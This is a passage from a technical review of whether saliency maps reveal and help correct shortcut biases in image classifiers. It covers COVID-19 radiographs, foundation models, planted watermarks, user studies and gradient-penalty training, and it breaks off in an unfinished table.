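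In this case, the maps mainly helped the team turn a general suspicion about the data into specific features it could edit. This required many maps because, as Janizek told the Allen School, a network might appear to behave well on a handful of radiographs, and the problems become clear only with many.

### Foundation models and anomaly detectors

Many developers now start with a foundation model, a large network that someone else has trained on a broad collection of data, instead of training a classifier from scratch. They then train a small classifier on the model's representation, the list of numbers it computes for each image. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, warns that a flaw in the foundation model can spread to every model built on it.

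Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for such flaws in models trained without labels for a specific task, and describe them as widespread in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024). The journal version is titled *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025).

A model of this kind has no class score to explain, so the researchers explained the similarity between its representations of two images, Φ(x) and Φ(x′), measured by their dot product. Their method, BiLRP, divides this number among pairs of input features, one from each image. Suppose the representation is the single number 3 × text + 1 × lung, and both features equal 1 in both radiographs. Each representation is then 4 and the similarity is 16. BiLRP would trace most of this similarity to the text, since the text–text pair contributes 9, the two mixed pairs 3 each, and the lung–lung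 pair 1.

Kauffmann and colleagues found this pattern in PubMedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and their captions. They combined NIH radiographs with a COVID-19 repository, much as DeGrave and colleagues had done, and trained a classifier on PubMedCLIP's representations. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. The classifier was right on all 45 negative test images from the NIH but wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the 25 negative test images from the repository.

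The researchers show maps for two pairs of positive radiographs, and in both pairs the similarity came mainly from text written on the images. That could explain the false alarms, because text does not separate positive from negative images within the repository. The researchers could draw the maps without knowing where each image came from, but they had deliberately built a dataset of a kind already known to cause problems.

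They also tested three general-purpose models on photographs. CLIP learned by matching images with captions, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins learned to recognise two altered versions of the same photograph. The maps suggested that CLIP recognised garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner, and that all three models responded to people in photographs of fish. To check this, the researchers put a logo on every truck photograph, and separately tested the classifiers on fish photographs that all contained people. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in per cent.

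| Model | Trucks, original | Trucks, all with logo | Fish, original | Fish, all with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Network trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

The logo clearly affected CLIP and hardly affected the others, as the maps had suggested. The evidence about people is less consistent. On the fish photographs, Barlow Twins lost 7.5 points, but CLIP lost only 2.7. The network trained with labels also lost 2.0 points, so part of the loss may come from those images being harder. Earlier work on networks trained with labels had already reported the logo for garbage trucks.

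Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these effects less to the data than to the way the models learn. Reading text in a picture helps CLIP match the picture to its caption. SimCLR and Barlow Twins compare cropped versions of a photograph, and a person in the centre tends to remain after cropping. In such cases, reliance on text or people is not evidence of dataset bias.

Their last case is a simple detector of manufacturing defects, which compares each new image with images of products without defects. A saliency map over the pixels mostly highlighted the defects, but it also highlighted some of the background for no clear reason. The researchers then divided the scores by frequency as well as position, and found that much of the background signal came from very fine detail. To test this, they switched to a method of shrinking the images that smooths such detail away. The detector then missed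 26% of defects, up from 4%, even though the image quality had improved. An ordinary saliency map could not have identified the problem so clearly, because fine detail is a property of the whole image rather than of one position.

### Faces, hair and neckties

Biases involving people have also been a subject for attribution maps, mostly where researchers already knew about the correlation. In CelebA, blond hair is much more common among the women than among the men. Marani, Hanini and colleagues (2024), in *ViG-Bias*, asked whether the Grad-CAM maps of a hair-colour classifier fall on the hair or on the face, which they took to represent gender. They used a segmentation program to outline both regions and kept the parts of each map with a value of at least 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then computed the intersection over union:

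IoU = (area in both the map and the region) / (area in either)

If the highlighted part of a map covers 400 pixels, the face covers 600, and 300 pixels belong to both, the IoU is 300/700, or 0.43. For photographs that did not fit the correlation, such as those of blond men, the maps overlapped significantly more with the face than with the hair.

This result is consistent with reliance on gender but does not establish it. Marani and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.7 by looking at the maps, and IoU depends on the sizes of the regions. Grad-CAM maps are also coarse, so they may not separate hair from the face next to it. In this comparison, they did not alter either region to see whether the prediction changed.

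Several existing programs search for groups of images on which a classifier does badly, and some also describe what the images have in common. Marani and colleagues then used the Grad-CAM maps to limit these programs to the parts of each image that the maps highlighted. This improved three such programs on CelebA, Waterbirds and NICO++. The maps therefore contained usable information about the biases, at least on benchmarks whose biases were known.

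*Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal using Saliency Maps* (Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues, 2025) examined the effect of neckties on smile recognition in CelebA. Neckties are strongly associated with men, so a classifier could use them to infer gender. The researchers measured the share of LRP scores that fell inside a rectangle around the necktie. Averaged over 128 images, the maps gave the necktie area considerable weight. In photographs of smiling people with neckties, that area counted against a smile. Integrated gradients led to the same conclusions.

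The researchers had strengthened the correlation between neckties and smiling by leaving out some of the photographs. The study shows what a classifier can learn from such a correlation, but not that a classifier trained on the original collection would learn the same thing. It also illustrates why an audit for demographic bias has to measure error rates as well as draw maps. One way to make a classifier fairer is to change the score at which it predicts a smile, which can alter how error rates differ between groups. The maps stay the same because the classifier's scores have not changed.

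### Missed biases and searches that found nothing

Researchers are more likely to publish a striking bias than an audit that found none, so the published cases cannot show how often saliency maps succeed in finding bias. Large audits do not necessarily solve this. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays*, DeGrave and colleagues audited hundreds of models, but these were variations on one design, and the team already had reason to distrust the data. Their results are therefore weak evidence of what the same method would find in an arbitrary dataset.

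*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a method that does not use saliency maps, and it is a rare report of negative results. The method uses models that can each detect only one kind of shortcut, such as a difference in sharpness. If such a model can separate the positive radiographs in a dataset from the negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The models found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public COVID-19 dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had assembled. Those three may still contain other biases, such as tokens or positioning, but the results show that researchers can test several datasets for one suspected bias and report where it is absent.

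Maps have also failed to reveal biases. A manual inspection missed the aeroplane padding. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux used one network to outline the lungs and a second to diagnose COVID-19. The LRP maps highlighted areas that radiologists also considered important, but performance still differed between internal and outside data, and they concluded that a dataset bias remained. A network can use the right region of an image but the wrong information within it, such as the contrast of the lungs in one hospital's images.

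Most of these biases were known or suspected beforehand. The COVID-19 researchers already suspected their data, the researchers who studied hair colour and neckties chose correlations they already knew about, and the ink on skin photographs was suspected before anyone measured its saliency. The source tag and the padding were surprises. There is good evidence that saliency maps can help identify which part of an image a model relies on once someone suspects a problem. There is much less evidence that they uncover unsuspected biases, and the padding case suggests that doing so may require comparing many maps automatically.

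Outside image classification, researchers have often recognised such effects only after publishing apparently good results. *Chemical and biological language models in molecular design* gives the example of graph networks that predict how strongly a drug binds to a protein. Researchers first concluded that the networks had learned how the two molecules interact. Later control calculations and attribution analyses showed that the networks relied largely on remembering similar drugs from the training data, since similar drugs tend to bind to the same proteins with similar strength. The control calculations tested this separately from the attribution analyses, which helped to explain the result.

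The main image cases all used methods other than the plain gradient. The horse, aeroplane and necktie studies used LRP, the work on foundation models used an extension of it, and the others used Expected Gradients or Grad-CAM. The success of these methods therefore doesn't show that the plain gradient would have found the same features. Saturation could make the plain gradient at a token small for a classifier as confident as the COVID-19 networks.

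## Do saliency maps expose a bias that was planted on purpose?

Nobody has a complete list of the biases in a real dataset. If a saliency map shows nothing suspicious, the model may be sound or the map may have missed a bias, and it is hard to tell which. Experimenters avoid this problem by planting a bias. They add a mark to the training images of one class, train a model on them, and check that the model relies on the mark. They then know what a map should highlight. A second model, trained without the mark, shows what the maps look like when there is no bias. Researchers have done the same with words in text and with an extra feature in graphs, but most experiments use images.

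For *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency*, an interactive article from December 2022, Google PAIR trained three classifiers on photographs of cats and dogs, adding a watermark to the corner of none, half or all of the cat photographs. The classifier trained without watermarks and the one trained with every cat watermarked did about equally well on test images in which the cats had watermarks. When the cats had no watermark, the classifier trained with every cat watermarked nearly always predicted "dog".

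PAIR scores a saliency map by the share of its most salient pixels that fall on the suspected feature, as in the study of ink on skin photographs. It takes the 0.5% of pixels with the highest squared gradients and calculates the share that fall inside the smallest rectangle containing the watermark.

When all the cats had watermarks in training, most of the highest gradients fell inside the rectangle, and the maps revealed the bias. The bias was less clear in maps of photographs without a watermark, and a few maps of misclassified cats didn't highlight the corner at all. The results were worse for the classifier trained with half the cats watermarked. Its maps still highlighted the watermark on most of the watermarked dogs that it mistook for cats. But it also mistook many unwatermarked cats for dogs, and very few of those maps highlighted the empty corner.

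PAIR concludes that saliency maps are poor at showing what is missing. A note in the article gives another possible reason the empty corner stayed dark. This classifier had learned to use the animals as well as the watermark, so it may have misclassified some cats because it had not learned to recognize cats well. In those cases the empty corner did not cause the mistake, and leaving it dark on the map was correct.

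PAIR also trained a classifier that relied on the animal's colour. Its saliency maps highlighted the face and body, as one would hope to see from a sound classifier. An animal's colour is in the same place as its shape, so the maps could not show which of the two the classifier was using. Someone who trusted these maps would have become more confident in a biased model.

### Making sure the model uses the planted feature

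A planted bias gives a known answer to check saliency maps against only if the model uses the bias. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted every bird in their training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The resulting classifier was right on 97% of pictures that showed only sky or bamboo, so it had learned the backgrounds. The researchers considered a map ideal if it highlighted only the background.

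Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, object that the ideal answer does not follow from the 97%. A model they trained on the same data was highly accurate on backgrounds alone and also on animals alone. A map that highlights the bird could therefore be correct, but the test would count it as a mistake.

Their own experiments make the original content of the images useless. They take photographs of two bird species and, for each photograph, keep the label with probability r and flip it otherwise. With r = 0.5 the labels are random, and nothing about the birds predicts them. They then alter the images according to the new labels, for example by adding a watermark to every positive image. A model that ignores the watermark can expect to be right only half the time. If it knew nothing about the watermark, its chance of getting at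 least 190 of 200 test images right would be

Σ C(200, n) / 2²⁰⁰ for n = 190 to 200 ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁴⁴

so an accuracy of 95% proves that the model relies on the watermark. The proof says nothing about which images it uses the watermark for. A model might predict "negative" because the watermark is missing, so Zhou and colleagues also accept highlights on the place where a watermark would have been.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, keep the real labels and measure reliance instead. Their spurious score is the probability that adding the planted feature switches a prediction to class c, the class that had the feature in training:

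score = P(prediction with the feature = c | prediction without it ≠ c)

If a model assigns 100 untagged radiographs to classes other than c, and adding a tag moves 90 of them to c, the score is 0.9. The researchers call a model biased if it scores above 0.85 for one of their planted features, and normal if it scores below 0.1 for every planted feature and every class. They leave out the models in between, although partial reliance made the maps less informative in PAIR's demonstration.

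Each design has a drawback. Random labels make the task artificial, because only the planted feature is worth learning. The spurious score keeps a realistic task, but a high score shows only that the tag can override everything else in the image. The model may still use the rest of the image, so an ideal map restricted to the tag is open to some of the same criticism as the one restricted to the background.

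### A tag, stripes and a blurred background

In the 2022 experiments, Adebayo and colleagues used hand radiographs in five age groups, knee radiographs in five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They planted one of three features in a single class: a small text tag, a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. On the hand radiographs, the tag read "MGH" and appeared only on children who had not reached puberty. They trained five models of each kind from different random starting points and averaged the results.

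Four measures compare pairs of maps:

- **Known signal:** the biased model's map of a tagged image against the ideal map, which highlights only the tag. A high score is good.
- **Cause for concern:** the biased model's map of an untagged image against the normal model's map of the same image. A high score is bad, because the biased model's maps would then look ordinary to anyone who examined only untagged images.
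- **False alarm:** the normal model's map of a tagged image against the biased model's map of it. A high score is bad.
- **False alarm against the ideal:** the normal model's map of a tagged image against the ideal map for the biased model. A high score is again bad, since the normal model does not rely on the tag.

The similarity score is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures. The researchers treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. Two pictures of random noise score below 0.00023. The table gives the results for the plain gradient. The paper gives no values for the last measure with blur.

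| Images and planted feature | Known signal | Cause for concern | False alarm | False alarm against the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, tag | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Knees, tag | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Dog breeds, tag | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Hands, blur | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 | – |
| Knees, blur | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.36 | – |
| Dog breeds, blur | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.55 | – |

The tag's results in the first column are much less encouraging when compared with the last column. On the radiographs, the biased model's maps matched the ideal only slightly better than the normal model's maps did. On the dog breeds, the normal model's maps matched it at least as well (0.76, against 0.71 for the biased model). An auditor therefore could not have inferred from a map's resemblance to the tag that the model relied on the tag.

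Guided backpropagation had the highest known-signal scores with the tag, from 0.76 to 0.88. It also had the highest false-alarm scores, and its maps of normal models scored 0.61 to 0.81 for similarity to the ideal.

Adebayo and colleagues infer that the maps highlight tags even when a model ignores them. The way SSIM works leaves room for a less interesting explanation. The index compares two pictures window by window:

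SSIM = (2μ_a μ_b + k₁)(2σ_ab + k₂) / ((μ_a² + μ_b² + k₁)(σ_a² + σ_b² + k₂))

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the brightness in each window, σ_ab is the covariance, and k₁ and k₂ are small constants. If both windows are black, only the constants remain and the score is 1. The ideal map for a tag is black almost everywhere, so if the tag covered 5% of the image, a completely black map would score above 0.9 despite highlighting nothing. Part of the normal model's 0.76 could therefore come from dark areas that its maps share with the ideal map, and a comparison with random noise does not rule this out. The score fails to separate the two models either way, but this possibility makes the 0.76 weaker evidence that the normal model's maps highlighted the tag.

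The same property makes it risky to compare the tag with the blur. The ideal map for a blurred background is bright over most of the image, so a mostly dark map scores badly. In one set of figures for the hand radiographs in the appendix, the plain gradient's similarity to the ground truth is 0.68 for the tag, 0.78 for the stripes and 0.70 for the blur, and this last number is hard to reconcile with the 0.21 in the table. It is still plausible that maps do poorly on features that have no distinct location, given PAIR's result for colour, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

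### Maps of images without the planted feature

Someone who doesn't suspect a tag may never look at a tagged image. The cause-for-concern score is meant to represent this situation, and Adebayo and colleagues cite it as evidence that the maps fail to reveal unknown biases. Guided backpropagation's scores with the tag, 0.64 to 0.75, support this claim. The plain gradient scored only 0.32 to 0.42. The paper defines lower scores as better, and on its scale these scores mean that the maps of biased and normal models looked only weakly alike.

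The plain gradient's low scores do not show that the maps work, either, because two normal models trained from different starting points might produce maps that differ just as much. The researchers had five normal models for each task but report no comparison between them.

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, include this comparison. They trained 12 normal networks on ImageNet that differed only in their random starting points. They then gave each suspect network an anomaly score for each image:

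A = (average distance from the suspect's map to the normal maps) / (average distance between two normal maps)

A separate network computes the distance, which approximates how different two pictures look to a person. If normal maps are typically 0.2 apart and the suspect's map is 0.3 from them, the score is 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5. A method detects a suspect network if the network's average score over 50 ordinary photographs is higher than every normal network's.

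Four of the suspect networks had a planted bias. The number of the correct class appeared in the bottom right corner of 10%, 30%, 50% or all of their training images. The 50 test photographs had no such number, so the test resembles the cause-for-concern measure but adds the comparison that measure lacks. The researchers also tested whether the anomaly score was higher for photographs with a number than for those without, using 40 of each. The table gives the AUCs for this second test, where values from 0.4 to 0.6 are indistinguishable from chance.

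| Method | Biased networks detected | AUC, 10% | AUC, 30% | AUC, 50% | AUC, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 4 of 4 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| Guided backpropagation | 2 of 4 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 1 of 4 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 of 4 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Integrated gradients therefore distinguished every biased network from the normal ones, even on photographs without the planted number. This counts against a blanket claim that maps of unmarked images contain no trace of a bias, but Grad-CAM's results support that claim. The experiment did not test the plain gradient.

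The AUC of 0.42 for integrated gradients is odd because that network had the strongest bias, and Denain and Steinhardt also found it surprising. One possible reason is that the network never saw an image without a number during training. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell sharply, so its maps may have been abnormal with or without the number.

Six networks had a backdoor, which makes a network give a wrong answer chosen by an attacker when an image contains a small pattern of pixels. Integrated gradients detected only one of the six from ordinary photographs. When the images contained the pattern, all four attribution methods detected the backdoored networks with AUCs of 0.94 or more. No method detected the three networks whose training data lacked an entire class.

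The researchers designed these tests to be easy, so a failure is more informative than a pass. An auditor rarely has a dozen unbiased copies of the model. A high anomaly score also shows only that a network is unusual, not that a number in the corner is the reason.

### Where the highlights fall

When Zhou and colleagues used random labels, a good map should have placed almost all of its scores in the altered region. They measured this with

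Attr% = (sum of |score| in the altered region) / (sum of |score| in the whole image)

Researchers trained 100 networks on pairs of similar bird species with one of five alterations: a watermark, blur, noise, or a change in brightness or hue. About 70 networks exceeded 95% accuracy, so they had to be relying on the alteration. None of the five saliency methods, which included the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, consistently scored close to 100% at locating it. SHAP did best, averaging 69% for alterations that covered 40% of the image, where a map of random scores would get 40%.

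The methods were often better at detecting a watermark's presence than its absence, as in PAIR's demonstration. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network predicts "negative" by default unless it detects the watermark, in which case no part of the image prompts the negative prediction. They also tracked the networks during training. As accuracy rises, a network must be relying more on the alteration, so the alteration's share of the scores should rise too. This happened clearly only for SHAP with watermarks.

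A further experiment varied r, the probability of keeping the original label, from 0.5 to 1. When r is above 0.5, the birds also help predict the label, so a network may legitimately use them and there is no single correct way to divide the credit. The Shapley value still implies that, for a perfectly accurate network, the altered region should receive at least 1.5 − r of the total credit, or 70% when r is 0.8. For watermarks, the plain gradient met this minimum, but only on images that had a watermark. With the other alterations, many maps fell below it.

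Location was also the difficulty in *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation*, in which Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues (2019) studied networks that label every pixel of an image. The researchers placed handwritten digits on backgrounds with one texture in the upper half and another in the lower half. In the biased versions, one digit always appeared with a particular texture in one half. The networks outlined that digit less accurately once the textures were random, which showed that they had learned the association.

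The plain gradient and SmoothGrad did not reliably show that the background mattered more for the biased digit. A version of integrated gradients without its final multiplication responded to the bias but also gave high scores to the backgrounds of unbiased digits. All three placed about half of their background scores in the correct half of the image, no better than guessing. A method that searches for the smallest part of the background needed to preserve the prediction placed more than 90% there. Hoyer and colleagues developed that method themselves, and it requires many runs of the network for each map.

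Simple marks in a fixed place are easier to find. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a classifier that learned to associate a white square in the corner with cars. It was right on 98.0% of test images with the square and 63.0% of those without, while a classifier trained on unaltered images scored 83.5% and 86.5%. On images with the square, the saliency map peaked in the corner 96% of the time and the Grad-CAM map 100% of the time. Without the square, the figures dropped to 56% and 92%.

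The textbook recommends Grad-CAM because averaging over a whole channel suppresses noise from individual pixels. But Grad-CAM did worst in the tests by Denain and Steinhardt, and it did not reveal the red square that Bacha and George had planted on images of sheep. In a second experiment, Bacha and George planted a patch on varying numbers of dog photographs in the training set, then added it to test photographs of ships. When the patch was more common in training, the network misclassified more of the ships as dogs, and a larger share of the highlights fell on the patch. Those highlights were on the training images that had most influenced the mistakes, so someone first had to add the patch to the ships to cause them.

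Combining many maps can help when the planted feature is rare. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) divides each image into segments, such as "sky" or "person", and records the average saliency of each segment in a table. The tables revealed planted shortcuts that appeared in only a small fraction of the images and hardly affected accuracy. The method depends on the segmentation program recognising the spurious feature as a separate segment, which is unlikely for blur or differences in colour.

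Studies with different designs have also found false alarms. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) built pairs of models in which a feature is known to matter more to one model than to the other. Some methods were more likely than others to present an unimportant feature as important. *Feature salience* (2026) tested watermarks and changes in the lightness of whole images, and concluded that explanations depend more on how conspicuous a feature is than on how much it reveals about the label. A saliency map may therefore highlight a watermark because the model relies on it or because it has sharp edges.

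Because the results vary so much with the method and the planted feature, Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers test their chosen maps before examining a real model. They would train a similar model that has to use a known feature, then check that the maps highlight it. A test with a watermark would provide little evidence about whether the same maps can reveal a bias in colour.

### What people conclude from the maps

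A map can contain evidence of a bias that its user overlooks. To find out whether people notice, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The participants included 30 machine-learning researchers and 52 people with no knowledge of the field. Adebayo and colleagues told one group that the model might rely on a spurious feature, but did not tell the other.

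Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps. Others saw concept scores, which measure how strongly a class depends on a concept, such as "hospital tag" or "floppy ears", defined with example images. A third group saw the training images that had most influenced a prediction, and a control group saw only the model's predictions. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Biased model, not told | Normal model, told | Biased model, told |
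|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

None of the explanations led uninformed participants to reject the biased model. SmoothGrad made them more hesitant, with a median rating of 3 compared with 4 in the control group, but 3 is the middle of the scale and a real deployment decision has no neutral option. Telling participants about the possible bias did not change the SmoothGrad result. Only concept scores lowered the median to 2, and they require someone to have already thought of the spurious feature and collected examples of it. Informed participants who saw no explanation were more willing to deploy the biased model than the normal one.

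These results are better evidence for the paper's conclusion about unknown biases than its cause-for-concern scores, but they concern SmoothGrad, not the plain gradient.

The plain gradient did somewhat better in the 2020 study. Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs of four dog breeds at a time, with the model's predictions and one kind of map. With the plain gradient or SmoothGrad, the median recommendation was 4 for the normal model and 2 for a model that relied on backgrounds. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both models. The maps did influence participants, since most of those who judged the biased model said the map did not highlight the part of the image they expected.

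Their opinions of the biased model still varied widely, and some recommended it. Participants more firmly rejected models with other faults, such as one trained partly on wrong labels, mainly because the predictions were visibly wrong. That clue is missing when a spurious feature makes a biased model accurate on the test images. A background covers much more of a photograph than a tag does, which may explain why more people noticed the background.

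*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier, often repeated experiment in which researchers trained a classifier on wolves photographed in snow and huskies photographed without it. Participants trusted the classifier less after seeing which parts of the images it used. Alqaraawi and colleagues point out that this was a simple two-class model with an obvious bias, and doubt that the result applies to more complex networks.

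Their own study used a network that recognises 20 kinds of object and had no planted bias. They asked 64 people to predict whether it would detect a cat or a horse in 14 new photographs, after studying 12 similar examples for each. People who saw LRP maps of the examples were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who did not (P = 0.045). The maps drew attention to features that the network responded to, but this barely helped people anticipate its behaviour. Anyone who can't predict what a model will do with a new image would probably also struggle to predict how a bias will affect it.

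*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of saliency map in a study of 166 participants. Nearly all of them felt they understood how to use the maps. For each of 12 classes, participants studied three photographs with their maps, then estimated the classifier's accuracy on that class and predicted which of six further photographs it would classify correctly.

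| Map | Average error in estimated accuracy | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18.1 points | 37% |
| Guided backpropagation | 20.3 points | 39% |
| LIME | 21.3 points | 40% |

Participants estimated accuracy better with Grad-CAM than with either of the other methods, and the difference was statistically significant but small. In predicting individual photographs, Grad-CAM was significantly better only than LIME. Participants trusted all three kinds of map about equally and were equally satisfied with them, so their opinions could not be used to tell which maps helped them. Guided backpropagation, not Grad-CAM, scored best on four of the seven mathematical measures of quality. On some of the measures, better scores were associated with worse estimates of accuracy.

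The study had no group without maps, so it can't show that any of the three was better than no map. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a stricter design, used with 1,150 participants and several classifiers, including a deliberately biased husky–wolf model. Some participants saw no maps, and others saw maps of whatever is visually conspicuous in a photograph, which do not depend on the classifier. The second comparison matters because almost any highlighting might make people look at a photograph more carefully.

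Much user research still focuses on whether people like the maps. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students viewed plain-gradient maps from networks trained in three ways. They rated whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. When a model is biased, a map is more useful if it lowers trust, so a study of this kind would need to include biased models before its ratings could be used to judge whether maps help people detect bias.

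## Can input gradients be used to correct a biased model?

When an audit shows that a model relies on a hospital's token, a developer can retrain the model with a penalty on its input gradients. Someone marks the token's pixels as irrelevant, and the penalty raises the training loss whenever the output is sensitive to those pixels. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that an ordinary training set contains images and labels but no information about what defines each class. The marks supply some of that information.

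Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed this loss:

L(θ) = −Σ_n Σ_k y_nk log p_nk + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_i (A_ni · ∂/∂x_ni Σ_k log p_nk)² + λ₂ Σ_j θ_j²

The first term is the cross-entropy, where p_nk is the predicted probability of class k for image n, and y_nk is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. It falls as the model gives the correct labels more probability. In the second term, A_ni is 1 if someone has marked feature i as irrelevant in image n, and 0 otherwise. This term takes the gradient of the log-probabilities summed over all classes and adds up its squared values at the marked features, so an image without marks adds nothing. The third term is weight decay, which keeps the parameters small. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

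Ross and colleagues shrink the gradients of irrelevant features instead of enlarging those of relevant ones. They do this because a sound model may have small gradients even on relevant features when it is confident, and nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be.

Choosing λ₁ is difficult because developers usually pick such settings by accuracy on held-out images. Those images contain the same bias, so this method would favour a model that uses the token. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equal in size. In their tests, being wrong by a factor of ten made little difference, but a far larger λ₁ left the model no better than guessing.

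### The penalty on a hospital tag

In the earlier example, the logit for "abnormal" is z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ − 3, with a weight of 2 for the bone finding and 4 for the tag. A simple version of the penalty uses the gradient of the logit. If someone marks the tag as irrelevant in every image, the penalty is λw₂², and a training step of size η changes the tag's weight to

w₂ − η · (mean of (p − y)x₂ + 2λw₂)

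At the second hospital from the earlier example, whose images have no tags, ordinary training left the weight at 4. With η = 0.1 and λ = 1, the penalty multiplies the weight by 0.8 at every step. The weight falls to 3.2, then 2.56, and is below 0.05 after 20 steps.

At the first hospital, the tag predicts the label, so the cross-entropy pushes the weight up while the penalty pushes it towards zero. The weight settles where the two balance, which is above zero but no higher than 1/(2λ), because the mean of (y − p)x₂ can't exceed 1. That limit is 0.5 for λ = 1 and 0.005 for λ = 100.

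The penalty may work less reliably on a deep network. If a ReLU blocks the gradient on images without a tag, the penalty has no effect on those images, and correcting the network requires marked images that contain the tag.

The exact penalty that Ross and colleagues chose has a further quirk. With two classes, the gradient of the summed log-probabilities is

∂/∂x_i [log p + log(1 − p)] = (1 − 2p) · ∂z/∂x_i

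For the patient with a strong finding and a tag, p is 0.953, so the tag's entry is −3.62 and its square is 13.1. But the factor 1 − 2p is zero when p is 0.5. A model can therefore reduce the penalty either by not using the tag or by moving p toward 0.5 for every patient, which may be why setting λ₁ too high led to guessing.

### Second derivatives

Ordinary training uses the derivative of the loss with respect to the parameters. If the loss contains an input gradient, that derivative includes terms of the form ∂²f/∂θ_j∂x_i, which measure how fast an entry of the saliency vector changes with a parameter. For the tag, ∂z/∂x₂ is w₂, and its derivative with respect to w₂ is 1.

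The pneumonia network described earlier has 6,963,081 parameters and takes 50,176 pixels as input, so it has about 350 billion of these mixed derivatives. Software computes only the combination needed for the update by running a second backward pass through the first one, but it must keep the intermediate values of both passes. In a ReLU network, the second derivatives with respect to the pixels alone are zero almost everywhere, but the mixed derivatives generally are not, so the penalty can still change the weights.

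In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) measured how much time and memory the gradient penalty adds when training a small digit classifier. One pass through the data took 4.7 seconds without a penalty and 11.2 seconds with the gradient penalty, and peak memory rose from 0.027 to 0.046 gigabytes. On a large network, the extra memory can force developers to train on fewer images at a time.

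### Early results on planted features

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a planted bias. Each image had a 4-by-4-pixel grey square in a random corner. The square's shade revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A small network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. When trained and tested on ordinary digits, it scored 96% on the test images. After the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, training with the penalty brought test accuracy on Decoy MNIST back to about 96%.

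Correcting a model can require few marked images. On a toy dataset in which two different rules both predicted the label, Ross and colleagues could switch the network from one rule to the other by marking about 5% of the images. When every training step included some marked images, 50 (0.2% of the data) were enough.

"Right for the Right Reasons" also describes a method that doesn't require anyone to mark the irrelevant features by hand. A network is trained, the features with the largest gradients are marked, and a second network is trained with a penalty on its gradients for those features. Further rounds repeat the process. On Decoy MNIST, one round restored ordinary accuracy, though by the last round the network sometimes used the decoy squares again. The method produces several networks that rely on different features, and an expert still has to decide which network relies on the right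 ones.

### Penalising contributions instead of gradients

Rieger and colleagues replaced the gradient with contextual decomposition, which calculates the contribution of a chosen group of features during the forward pass. At each layer it splits the values into a part β from the group and a part γ from everything else, and at the last layer the two parts add up to the logits. A softmax converts the group's contribution to a probability, and the penalty is the distance between that probability and a target set by the user. This needs only first derivatives. It didn't save time or memory on the small digit classifier, where it took 17.1 seconds and 0.068 gigabytes. It does save them when a developer freezes the early layers of a large network and trains only the last few.

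Both penalties worked on Decoy MNIST, where accuracy was 97.2% with contextual decomposition and 99.0% with gradients. The results differed on digits whose colour predicted the label in training but indicated the wrong label in testing. Colour has no location to mark, so Rieger and colleagues penalised the contributions of single pixels, which carry colour but not shape. The gradient penalty left accuracy at 0.2%, while contextual decomposition raised it to 31.0%, which is still poor for reading digits.

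The medical test used 21,654 photographs of skin lesions. About half of the benign photographs and none of the malignant ones contained coloured patches, which a program located by their colour. The table gives the results for test photographs without patches.

| Training | AUC |
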